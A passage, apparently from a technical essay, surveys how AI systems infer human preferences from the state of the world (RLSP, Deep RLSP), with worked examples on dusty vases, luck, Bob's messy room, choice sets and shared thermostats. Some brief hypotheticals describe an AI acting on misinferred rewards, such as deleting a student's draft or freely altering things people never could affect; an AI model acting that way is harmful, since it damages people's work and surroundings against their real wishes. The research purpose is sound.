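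An even prior gives too much weight to the possibility that people like dust. Suppose instead that 1% of people like it, 19% are indifferent and 80% want their vases clean. The robot that knows about dust then concludes that there is a 56% chance Alice wants the vase clean and a 2% chance she likes dust. The other robot is still 77% sure that she likes it.

A robot that doesn't know about dust also learns too little from a clean vase. A vase stays clean only if someone keeps cleaning it, so a robot that knows about dust, starting from the even prior, becomes 92% sure that Alice likes the vase clean. The robot that doesn't know about dust expects the vase to stay clean on its own. It ends up at 48% for an Alice who likes the vase clean and 47% for an indifferent one, and so misses a preference that Alice spends effort on every week.

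### The toy train

RLSP avoided this kind of mistake with the toy train. Shah and colleagues gave every possible train position its own feature, so RLSP could have inferred that Alice wanted the train exactly where the robot first saw it. But unless Alice steps on the train, it passes through the same squares at the same times whatever she wants. The train positions in the simulated pasts therefore match the ones RLSP predicts, and the weights on those positions stay at zero.

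The feature for a broken train is different, because an indifferent Alice would sometimes step on the train and break it. RLSP gave that feature a negative weight, and the penalty grew slightly when the researchers withheld Alice's starting point. They suggest that some of the possible starting points were closer to the train, which gave her more chances to break it.

A method that only penalises the loss of reachable states took the same route as RLSP, because nobody can repair the train. AverageFeatures, which copies the features of $s_0$ without considering how they arose, failed to protect the breakable objects when Lindner and colleagues reran the test. Copying whatever is common can also prevent improvements. Most cliffs have no warning signs, so a robot that kept cliffs looking the way they usually do might stop people from putting up a sign.

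RLSP had the correct dynamics in all these tests, so they can't show how much a small error would matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for a wide class of behavioural models, including the Boltzmann-rational one, any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, allows the inferred reward to be almost unrelated to the true one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had instead presumed that if the dynamics were nearly right, the inferred reward would rank behaviours in nearly the right order.

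For example, suppose Alice waters a plant, and the robot estimates that it has a 50% chance of flowering. Any reward function that fits her behaviour will fit equally well with 1,000 added when the plant flowers after watering and 1,000 subtracted when it doesn't, because the two changes cancel on average. But if the true chance is 51%, they make watering worth 20 more on average, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Larger changes would do the same damage with an even smaller error in the estimate.

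This worst-case result doesn't imply that a typical small error does much harm. Skalse and Abate also note that a designer might avoid the problem by restricting which reward functions the system considers, provided the true one is still among them. RLSP's short list of features is such a restriction, but it wouldn't protect a robot that knows nothing about dust, because the dusty vase example goes wrong with only one feature.

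### Bad luck

Dust is predictable, but accidents are not. If Alice brushes past a shelf and a vase falls, the broken vase is partly the result of her choice of route and partly of chance. RLSP handles this with the correction for luck mentioned earlier. For one complete past, the direction in which the algorithm moves the weights is

$$\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) \;-\; \mathcal{F}(s_{-T}) \;+\; \sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{F}(s'_{t+1})\big] - \mathcal{F}(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

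Here $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the expected total of each feature from state $s$ onwards, given the algorithm's current guess about Alice. The formula starts with the features that occurred and subtracts those expected at the beginning. The last sum is the correction. At each step, it takes what Alice could have expected from her action, averaged over all the possible results $s'_{t+1}$, and subtracts what she could expect after the result that occurred.

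Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally convenient routes. One poses no risk to the vase, and the other passes close enough that she has a 10% chance of knocking it over. The robot starts with a weight of zero on broken vases, so it assigns equal probability to each route. The table shows how much each possible observation then shifts that weight.

| The robot finds | With the correction | Without it |
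|---|---|---|
| A broken vase | +0.05 | +0.95 |
| An intact vase | −0.003 | −0.05 |

A broken vase means Alice took the risky route. She would have been a little less likely to take it if she minded breakages, so with the correction, the algorithm treats the accident as weak evidence that she doesn't mind. Without the correction, it treats the breakage as something she wanted. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, the weight on breakage settles at 0.05 with the correction and 0.95 without it. Both robots misjudge Alice if she was merely unlucky, but an instruction or a sensible prior can easily outweigh 0.05.

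Lindner and colleagues left the correction out of Deep RLSP because it takes a lot of computation and is zero in expectation. It is also zero in expectation in this example, because the vase breaks 5% of the time under the robot's starting assumptions, so the large upward pushes and the small downward ones cancel over many rooms. But Alice has only one room. Deep RLSP averages over 200 simulated pasts, but they all end in the same $s_0$ with the same broken vase, so the averaging can't remove the effect of the accident. Several independent observed states would help, and Deep RLSP can use them. Photographs of one room on different days wouldn't be independent, because the vase stays broken.

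Leaving out the correction probably did little harm in the tests with simulated robot bodies. Shah and colleagues show that the correction is exactly zero when each action has only one possible result, and Lindner and colleagues describe their physics simulator as "almost deterministic". Leaving it out could matter more in a house with a cat, which is much less predictable.

Other researchers have run into the same problem when training agents on past attempts. Some methods label each attempt with the total reward it earned, then ask the agent for behaviour that earns a high total. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang and Schuurmans (2022) point out that when chance plays a large part, a high total may be due to luck, and an agent that repeats the same actions can get a very different result. They remove information about the environment's randomness from the label, and their agents did significantly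 better in highly random environments. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes the same failure and proposes a different remedy, which may not work if the system can't learn a reasonably good model of the environment's dynamics. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) treats chance as the moves of an imaginary second agent, so that the total reward can be split into a part the real agent caused and a part it couldn't control.

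These methods can learn the role of luck from records of many attempts. A robot that observes only one state has no such records, so RLSP's correction depends on the probabilities the designer supplies. If the designer wrongly assumes that anyone who takes the risky route will certainly break the vase, a broken vase raises the weight by 0.5 even with the correction, ten times as much as it should.

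### Oxygen and other free goods

A robot can also overlook things that people badly want if nobody had to work for them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but RLSP would not infer this preference because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do. It would be there whether or not people cared about it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight stays at zero.

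RLSP is based on the premise that the world is already arranged to suit people. This is true of the oxygen in the air, but RLSP also assumes that people made their surroundings suit them, and here evolution adapted people to the air instead. Shah and colleagues think this difference has limited relevance for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems.

Carbon dioxide could produce a worse mistake, since people have long been adding it to the atmosphere as a by-product of burning fuel to keep warm and to travel. If the list of features includes carbon dioxide but leaves out warmth and travel, which can explain the burning, RLSP may infer that people want more of the gas. RLSP gave carpets a positive weight for a similar reason, when Alice was only trying to reach the door.

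People also can't show what they want for things beyond their reach. Nobody can rearrange a distant quasar, so its condition is no evidence of anyone's wishes. This is harmless as long as the AI system can't affect quasars either. It becomes dangerous when an AI system can change things that people never could. The system would find that people had left those things alone, infer that they had no preference, and see no reason to avoid changing them.

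RLSP returns a single best estimate, so it gives a weight near zero both to things that Alice has shown she doesn't care about and to things she never had a chance to influence. The slower variant of RLSP, which samples many plausible weights, could distinguish the two cases. The range of weights for oxygen would be as wide as before the robot looked, while the range for something Alice had often ignored would have narrowed around zero. The crude rule of changing as little as possible does better than RLSP here, because it would leave the air alone.

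### What survives to be seen

So far the robot has been able to see everything that mattered in $s_0$. But evidence also disappears over time, some kinds faster than others.

Suppose Alice starts with five vases, breaks them at the rates in the earlier example, and throws the pieces away. After 20 passes, the robot finds one intact vase. If it assumes she started with one, it calculates odds of 6.7 to 1 that she is careful. If it knows she started with five, it calculates odds of about 80 to 1 that she is indifferent, because a careful Alice would hardly ever have broken four. With the shards gone, the robot can't tell from the room which calculation to use.

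Objects that last are also overrepresented in what a robot sees. Suppose Alice buys a bunch of flowers every week, throws it out a week later, and buys one vase a year. After two years, the robot will find one bunch of flowers and two vases. A robot that counted objects would conclude that she cares more about vases, although she has bought flowers about 104 times. To work out how often she buys something, the robot has to divide the number it sees by how long each one stays in the house.

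Social scientists have used physical traces as evidence for decades. Webb and colleagues' 1966 book *Unobtrusive Measures* distinguishes erosion, such as the wear on a floor, from accretion, such as litter that people leave behind. Both depend on the material as well as on what people do. A carpet shows a path within a few years, while stone may take centuries, so a worn carpet in the hall and an unmarked stone floor in the kitchen don't mean that Alice spends more time in the hall. Even where wear accurately records where she walks, it doesn't show that she wants a worn carpet.

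This problem is hardest for archaeologists, because the people they study are long gone. Butzer (2008), in an essay on geoarchaeology, describes open-air sites as open systems and asks how burial and selective preservation have altered them. An archaeologist who finds stone tools but no baskets can't conclude that the people made no baskets, because the baskets may have rotted away. A household robot usually looks back over years rather than millennia, but food, paper and cut flowers also disappear within years.

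### How people tell arrangement from accident

In 2008, archaeologists found a vulture's wing bone in a German cave, with a notch at one end and a row of evenly rounded holes. Someone made a replica, blew into it, and got recognisable musical notes, which suggested that the bone was a flute about 40,000 years old. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) opens with this find, then reviews experiments showing that people without training, including children, make similar inferences.

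From infancy, people associate the creation of order with the presence of an agent. They do this too readily, crediting an agent even when they have no clear idea what it did. But Schachner and Kim found in 2018 that people stopped inferring an agent when they knew a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order, and in some cases the tendency reversed. Gravity alone can line up marbles along the lower edge of a tilted tray, for example. As with the dusty vase, a state is much weaker evidence that a person wanted it when the world can easily produce that state by itself.

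People also use mistakes as a clue that a person made something. In visual search tasks, they find block towers with small, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones, and they tend to think that overly perfect objects came from a factory. So a neater arrangement isn't always stronger evidence of human involvement. A slightly crooked row of shoes may be better evidence that Alice lined them up than a perfect row, which could have come from a shoe rack with fixed slots.

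Another clue is whether two people would have arrived at the same result independently. When two toy tracks share the same pointless detour, people infer that one builder copied the other. They don't infer copying if an obstacle makes the detour necessary, because anyone would have built it that way. A robot could apply this test to a room. It could infer little about Alice's taste from a table in the only corner where it fits, but a table in an awkward place would suggest that she had a reason for putting it there.

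In other experiments, people saw a pile of cookie crumbs or an arrangement of blocks and reconstructed what someone had done. A Bayesian model predicted their answers accurately. Like RLSP, it worked backward from the traces to the actions and goals that would have produced them. Simpler models trained on the scene's surface features couldn't account for the answers.

These results support the general approach, since people seem to combine physics and psychology much as the calculation does. But as with Chandra and colleagues' experiments, the match doesn't show that people's guesses are right. People also don't always reconstruct the past. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that someone who sees a messy room may simply call its owner disorganised, apparently without working out which actions made the mess.

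### Can the robot just learn the dynamics?

Dynamics don't depend on anyone's values, so an AI system should learn them as part of becoming capable, and the errors in this section should shrink as AI systems improve. This argument works well for the dusty vase, where even partial knowledge helps. Take the prior in which only 1% of people like dust, and suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that dust settles and that it doesn't. After seeing the vase, the robot gives only a 4% probability that Alice likes dust, close to the 2% it would give if it knew that dust settles. It also becomes 97% sure that dust settles, because a dusty vase would be so rare otherwise. This works only if the robot had already considered the possibility that dust settles.

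Applying general knowledge to a particular scene is harder. *See the past* (2025) gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, a photograph and a thermal image of a scene and asked them to reconstruct what had happened seconds or minutes earlier. The thermal image improved the results significantly because it showed the heat left behind on objects. The models still struggled to interpret these traces without a structured description of the scene, but with one they could infer, for example, that a book had been in someone's hand. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) adds ultraviolet images and requires the model to describe the most plausible earlier interaction in a fixed format. Both projects reconstruct the very recent past, whereas dust and wear build up over months.

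The robot also needs facts about this particular room, such as how much the shelf wobbles and whether the cat jumps on it. Shah and colleagues note that the robot can't learn these dynamics from a single state. They propose letting it learn them while acting in the environment, and revise its view of Alice's preferences as its model improves. Some household robots could already gather suitable data. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes systems that learn daily routines from sequences of object locations, and a robot could use the same sequences to learn what moves when nobody is at home. The robot would still be acting on its early, mistaken view of Alice while it learned.

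Lindner and colleagues tried learning the forward dynamics from recorded runs instead of relying on the simulator, but the rewards and behaviour that Deep RLSP then produced did not carry over to the actual environment. They had a related problem when they trained the pendulum's backward model on random movements. The pendulum fell over so quickly that the model never learned what a balanced pendulum looks like, so they had to add runs from an expert that could balance it.

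A robot that learns from ordinary homes may have a similar gap in its data. People wipe off dust, throw out sour milk and move cups back from the edge of the shelf, so the robot will seldom see what happens when nobody does.

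## People who err, neglect things or lack the means

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard for a robot to infer from this room how clean Bob would ideally like it. They use the example to explain why the state of the world can't completely replace other ways of learning what people want. The robot may know exactly how long Bob has lived there and how quickly clutter builds up, but it can still misjudge him because people don't always get round to doing what they want.

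### Bob's messy room

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on what the robot assumes about Bob's time. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that he wants the room tidy. If he wants it tidy and has time to clean, there is still a 10% chance of finding it messy, perhaps because friends came round last night. That chance is 80% if he wants it tidy but has no time, and 90% if he doesn't care.

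A robot that assumes Bob had time to tidy compares $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ with $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and its belief that he wants the room tidy falls from 80% to 31%. A robot that thinks there is a 50% chance he had no time puts the chance of a messy room at 45% if Bob wants it tidy, and its belief falls only to 67%. It also becomes 76% sure that he has been busy. If it could see his calendar and knew he'd had no time, its belief would fall only to 78%.

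Bob's schedule matters much less if the room is tidy. The robot that assumes he has time then becomes 97% sure that he wants it tidy, and the robot that isn't sure about his time becomes 96% sure. So ignoring people's limits mostly distorts what a robot infers from neglect. This matters because busy people have the most use for a household robot, and a robot that is only 31% sure Bob wants a tidy room may leave the mess.

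### Slips, habits, ignorance and lack of means

Being busy is only one reason a room might not match its owner's wishes. The table lists four reasons and shows whether the Boltzmann-rational model allows for each.

| Cause | Example | Does the model allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Bob misses the laundry basket | Yes |
| Systematic bias | He puts off the washing-up every night | No |
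| Ignorance | He shrinks a wool jumper in a hot wash | Not if the robot assumes he knew |
| Missing time, money or skill | He works double shifts | Only if the robot knows about the shifts |

The model suits random slips because they go in all directions and become rarer as they become more serious. Over many choices, they largely cancel out.

A bias pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time. Suppose Bob goes to bed without washing up on 24 evenings out of 30, and regrets it every morning. A robot that uses a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ would infer that leaving the dishes is worth about 1.4 more to him than washing them, because that difference gives a four-in-five chance of leaving them. Watching him for 300 evenings would only make the robot more confident in that inference.

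Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI system that instead blamed a bias towards short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

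RLSP can get people's preferences wrong when they don't know what their actions will do, because it uses the same dynamics to predict what happens in the room and to work out what Alice would plan. If she washed a wool jumper in hot water without knowing that it would shrink, the robot will assume she knew and infer that she wanted a smaller jumper.

When Bob lacks the means, by contrast, he may be making no mistake. If he has worked for sixteen hours, going to bed is probably the best thing he can do. A Boltzmann-rational model handles this correctly as long as it includes his shifts and how tired they make him, but neither is visible in the room. The same goes for a cracked window he can't afford to replace, or a crooked shelf he doesn't know how to fix.

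A designer might try to account for all of this by lowering $\beta$, which makes the robot expect more mistakes of every kind. At $\beta = 0$, the robot stays 80% sure that Bob wants the room tidy, whatever state it finds the room in. That protects Bob from the robot that assumed he had free time, but it also means ignoring the good evidence that a tidy room provides.

### What else could Bob have done?

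This problem is easier to see in Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice framework, which treats every piece of evidence about what someone wants as a choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated. Switching a robot off is a choice between that and letting it continue. The state of a room can also count as a choice among all the states the person could have left it in.

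The framework needs a choice set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains those options, and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. For a room, $\psi$ maps each state to all the pasts of length $T$ that end in it, with equal weight. The probability that someone with reward function $r$ leaves the room in state $s_0$ is then

$$P(s_0 \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s_0)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{s \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

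where $\xi$ is one possible past and $r(\xi)$ is its total reward. RLSP makes a slightly different calculation. It adds up the probabilities of separate pasts, while this formula averages their rewards before taking the exponential.

The sum in the denominator covers everything the person could have chosen. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only $s_0$, the fraction equals 1 whatever Bob wants, so the room is no evidence of his preferences. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path to the same place. People could have walked on the carpet and didn't, so the robot should keep off it too. But the carpet would be just as spotless if a locked door had kept everyone off it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot never observes an implicit choice set like this one, so it may get the set wrong and infer the wrong reward.

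A small calculation shows how wrong the robot's inference can be. Suppose a room can be filthy, messy or tidy. Each step towards tidy adds 1 to the reward of a Bob who likes tidiness and subtracts 1 from the reward of a Bob who likes mess. The robot starts out thinking the two Bobs are equally likely, then finds the room messy. With $\beta = 1$, and scoring only the final state for simplicity, its conclusion about what Bob likes depends entirely on what it thinks he could have done.

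| States the robot thinks Bob could have left | Probability that he likes tidiness |
|---|---|
| Messy or tidy | 27% |
| Filthy, messy or tidy | 50% |
| Filthy or messy | 73% |

If Bob has one free hour a week, enough to keep the room from becoming filthy but not to get it tidy, the last row is correct. He did the best he could, but the robot in the first row takes the result as a sign that he likes mess.

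*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route from the ones open to her. The robot saw her route, inferred her reward function as if she had chosen from a different set of routes, and planned its own route. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot collected than it would have with the correct set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error.

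| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.059 |

Regret can be negative because a wrong set sometimes happens to make the robot more confident of the right answer. The top two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one kind of error into the other. The researchers prove that such errors cancel on average if both orders are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

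In the bottom row, the median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the typical trial did no harm. A few trials with very high regret, almost 25 in the worst case, produced the high average. These happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one example, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, and inferred that she wanted long routes and plenty of lava. The robot that assumes Bob could have left his room messy or tidy makes the same mistake.

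The researchers suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, her choice will usually beat at least one alternative. In Bob's case, adding "filthy" to the list raises the robot's estimate from 27% to 50%. But the right answer is 73%, and the robot still assumes Bob had a choice he didn't have. The researchers also tested a realistic version of this error, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The robot's set included one more route, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. That addition produced a regret of 0.67.

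These experiments used demonstrated routes, although the paper also describes the state of the world as a choice among reachable states. The set of options is probably easier to get wrong with a room than with a route. Someone who sees only Bob's room has to guess why he isn't cleaning, while someone who watches him come home at midnight can see the reason.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

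The robot cannot work out both Bob's limits and his preferences just by watching him, however long it watches. It also needs further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every state. The planner includes all of the person's good sense, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function can produce that policy with a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always give $\pi$.

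There are many ways to explain why Bob drops his clothes on the floor. He may like having them there and be good at getting what he likes. He may hate it and reliably do the opposite of what he wants. Or he may want nothing and drop them by reflex. All three explanations predict his behaviour equally well, so further observation can't decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that if a robot makes no assumptions about Bob's planner, then whatever the robot does, some reward function fits Bob's behaviour and makes the robot's own behaviour at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

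Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually deal with perverse alternatives, favours the wrong explanations here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation.

1. Any explanation has to reproduce Bob's whole policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
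2. The perverse explanations add only a few lines to that program. One of them gives Bob a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and has him always take the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. A sensible explanation has to add much more, because it must specify which of his habits are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's biases would have to include details like these.

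The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They prove the other two on the assumption that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also prove that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

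"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an AI system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or reasoning that it can't derive from observation. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally. One shared assumption would be that people usually do things that make sense given their goals.

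RLSP already makes assumptions of this kind. Its positive value of $\beta$ rules out a Bob who always does the opposite of what he wants, and its short list of features can't express a reward for whatever he happens to do. With these assumptions, RLSP need not infer the opposite of what Bob wants, but the robot can't check them by watching him more. The assumption that he had time to clean is just as hard to check unless the robot has evidence about it besides the mess.

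### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how much a system can learn about people's biases while making very few assumptions. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it on the behaviour of simulated people in 8,000 small gridworlds. Of the twelve kinds of simulated person, some were perfectly rational, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the twelve also made random mistakes. They then had an agent plan perfectly with each inferred reward function, and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

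| What the system had to go on | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans the same way in every gridworld | 2.6% |
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to rational, with the details learned | 86.4% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of the gridworlds | 89.5% |

The system in the top row learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch. A version that learned them in turns did even worse, at −3.9%. In the fourth row, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a rational agent and then let it adjust to the person's behaviour. This small push towards rationality accounts for nearly all of the difference between 2.6% and 86.4%.

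The system that scored 2.6% still predicted people's actions well. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the perfectly rational person's actions, while the system that started from rationality predicted 64%. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a wrong reward function with a matching wrong planner can predict behaviour very well. A company that judged assistants by how well they predict users' behaviour could end up choosing the one that is worst at working out what users want.

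Part of the remaining error came from the neural network. With an exact planner, the system recovered 98% of the available reward from the perfectly rational person, compared with about 87% with the learned one. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to narrow this gap. But a better network wouldn't help the system in the top row, because its problem was a missing assumption.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when the system already knows which bias a person has. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Treating these people as Boltzmann-rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But when the system used the correct model, behaviour under seven of the eight kinds could be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour.

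In one example, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four reward functions tested, so an observer typically still gives the true one a probability of about 25%, which is no better than guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will go off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed. An observer who knows she plans only three steps ahead typically gives the true reward function a probability of about 50%.

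The same thing could happen in Bob's room. Suppose a cleaner comes every Friday. If Bob plans ahead, he leaves Thursday's mess for the cleaner whether or not it bothers him, so the room is no evidence of his preferences. If he never thinks past the same evening, he clears up on Thursday if he minds the mess and leaves it if he doesn't, so the robot can learn a lot from the room, provided it knows that he is short-sighted. If Bob plans ahead but the robot assumes he is short-sighted, it will conclude from Thursday's mess that he doesn't mind mess.

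Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the bias is often good enough. In many of their tests, knowing the type of irrationality but not its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The same is true in the example of Bob's room, where a robot that gave even odds to his being busy got from 31% to 67%, most of the way to the 78% it would have reached by seeing his calendar.

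### Do small errors stay small?

No model of Bob will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact condition for when an error in the model is harmless, assuming that the system sees a person's complete behaviour. By one standard the paper uses, an inferred reward function is good enough if it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the true one. An error is then harmless only if the person's real behaviour is what the model would have predicted for some reward function with the same ranking.

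A wrong value of $\beta$ meets this condition. If someone is twice as reliable as the robot assumes, they behave like a person of the assumed reliability who cares twice as much about everything, and doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking. A wrong $\beta$ can still cause trouble for RLSP, because the robot adds the inferred weights to the reward for following Alice's instruction. If the inferred penalty for breaking the vase is half what it should be, the reward for getting to the door quickly may outweigh it. Bob's habit of putting off the washing-up doesn't meet the condition, because the model would predict the same behaviour from someone who prefers dirty dishes, and that person ranks behaviours differently from Bob.

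Errors about the environment can be worse. In the earlier example of the flowering plant, a tiny error in the dynamics could hide a huge error in the reward. A similar problem can arise with the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Suppose the robot assumes that a reward one step away is worth 90% as much to Alice as one now. Add a bonus of 900 to her reward function for entering the kitchen, and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. When she enters, the later penalty counts as 900, so the two cancel and she behaves exactly as before. The robot therefore has no reason to reject this reward function. But if the true figure is 91%, the penalty counts as 910, and the visit is worth 10 less to her than it should be. With a bonus and penalty a hundred times larger, the error would be 1,000. RLSP's short list of features would exclude this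 particular case, as it would the one with the plant.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It does prove that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can lead the system to a badly wrong reward function. But the proof relies on changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the system recorded, and real biases are unlikely to match a dataset so precisely.

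Under milder conditions, they prove that the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred weights $\tilde\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's real choices $\pi^*$, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ reflects how sharply the choices respond to the weights. Halving the average divergence halves the upper limit on the squared distance.

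This result assumes that a single reward function fits best, which rules out tricks like the one with the kitchen. It also assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to the weights. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this second condition, but they found that many natural biases satisfy it. In gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and the same was true with demonstrations from real people.

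All these results concern behaviour that the system can watch, and the negative results carry over to a system that sees only a single state better than the positive ones do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a model is not robust to an error when the system sees someone's full behaviour, it is also not robust to that error when the system sees only something that follows from the behaviour, such as the probability of finding a room in a given state.

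Hong and colleagues' guarantee, however, depends on conditions that a single state often fails to meet. In the battery world, two preferences explained the same state about equally well, and the worked example with the vase had no best-fitting weight without a prior. A better model of people may well help a robot that sees only the room, but nobody has proved that it must.

### When bugs look like house style

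Coding agents use existing code as a guide to how the team wants things done, but not everything about the code reflects what the team wants. A missing check may be an oversight. A project without tests may belong to a team that always meant to write them after the next release. A clumsy date parser may come from someone who didn't know about the standard one, or from a time before the language had one. In that last case, an agent that takes the parser as a sign of the team's taste wrongly assumes that the team could have chosen a standard parser.

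Repetition can make a defect look deliberate. Suppose ten functions in a program catch every error and carry on without reporting it. A team that wants this would write a given function that way 90% of the time, and a team that wants errors reported would do so 30% of the time because of haste. Each function then favours the first team by 3 to 1, and ten functions written independently favour it by 59,049 to 1. But programmers often copy a nearby function. If the other nine were copied from the first without thought, there was only one decision, and all ten together still favour the first team by only 3 to 1.

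An agent that treats each of the ten existing functions as a separate decision will write the eleventh the same way. The next agent will then count the eleventh as further evidence of what the team wants, unless it knows that an agent wrote it.

In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents followed existing code very closely once the user's instructions gave the code precedence over the documentation. Xu and Wu didn't test defective code, but such an instruction wouldn't help an agent tell a convention from a defect.

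Agents have some evidence that a robot in Bob's room lacks. Programmers sometimes leave a comment saying that a fix is temporary, which is strong evidence that they ran out of time. The version history records who added each function and when, so an agent can check whether the standard date parser existed at that point, and whether ten identical functions were added in one afternoon.

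## States shaped by many people with conflicting aims

Even a robot that understood Bob perfectly could misread a flat that he shares. Most rooms and code bases are shaped by several people who want different things, but RLSP infers a single reward function to explain everything it observes. That reward function may describe preferences that none of those people has. Lindner and colleagues list this among the limitations of Deep RLSP. They point out that in any realistic environment many people act at once and constrain each other, and they expect handling this to require new algorithms.

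### A temperature that nobody wants

Suppose Alice and Bob share a flat with one thermostat. Alice wants it at 22 degrees and Bob wants it at 16. Each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, and they settle on the temperature $x$ that minimises

$$w_A\,(x-22)^2 + w_B\,(x-16)^2$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ measure how much influence each of them has. The result is a weighted average of the two wishes:

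$$x = \frac{22\,w_A + 16\,w_B}{w_A + w_B}$$

With equal influence, they settle on 19. If Alice's influence doubles, they settle on 20.

Alice and Bob share a flat where the thermostat is set to 19 degrees. A robot that assumes there is one occupant will infer that this person likes 19 degrees. It will then keep the flat at 19 while Bob is on holiday, although Alice would much rather have 22. It will also expect any change to be unwelcome, even though a small change in either direction would please one of them.

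Telling the robot that two people live there isn't enough, because many combinations of wishes and influence lead to the same temperature.

| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice's influence against Bob's | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16 | 2 to 1 | 20 |
| 22 | 18 | 1 to 1 | 20 |
| 22 | 14 | 3 to 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | any | 20 |
| 18 | 21 | 1 to 2 | 20 |

In the last row, Alice is the one who wants the flat colder. The robot has one equation with three unknowns (Alice's preferred temperature, Bob's, and their relative influence), and checking the thermostat every day won't help if nobody touches it. It can learn more when one of them is away. If the temperature drops to 16 in a week without Alice and rises to 22 in a week without Bob, the robot knows that Bob wants 16 and Alice wants 22. It can then work out from the usual 20 degrees that Alice has twice Bob's influence.

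The AI system still hasn't established why Alice has more influence than Bob. She may mind the wrong temperature twice as much as he does, or she may own the flat. If she minds twice as much, 20 degrees minimizes their total discomfort. If they mind equally and she just gets her way more often, 19 would be better.

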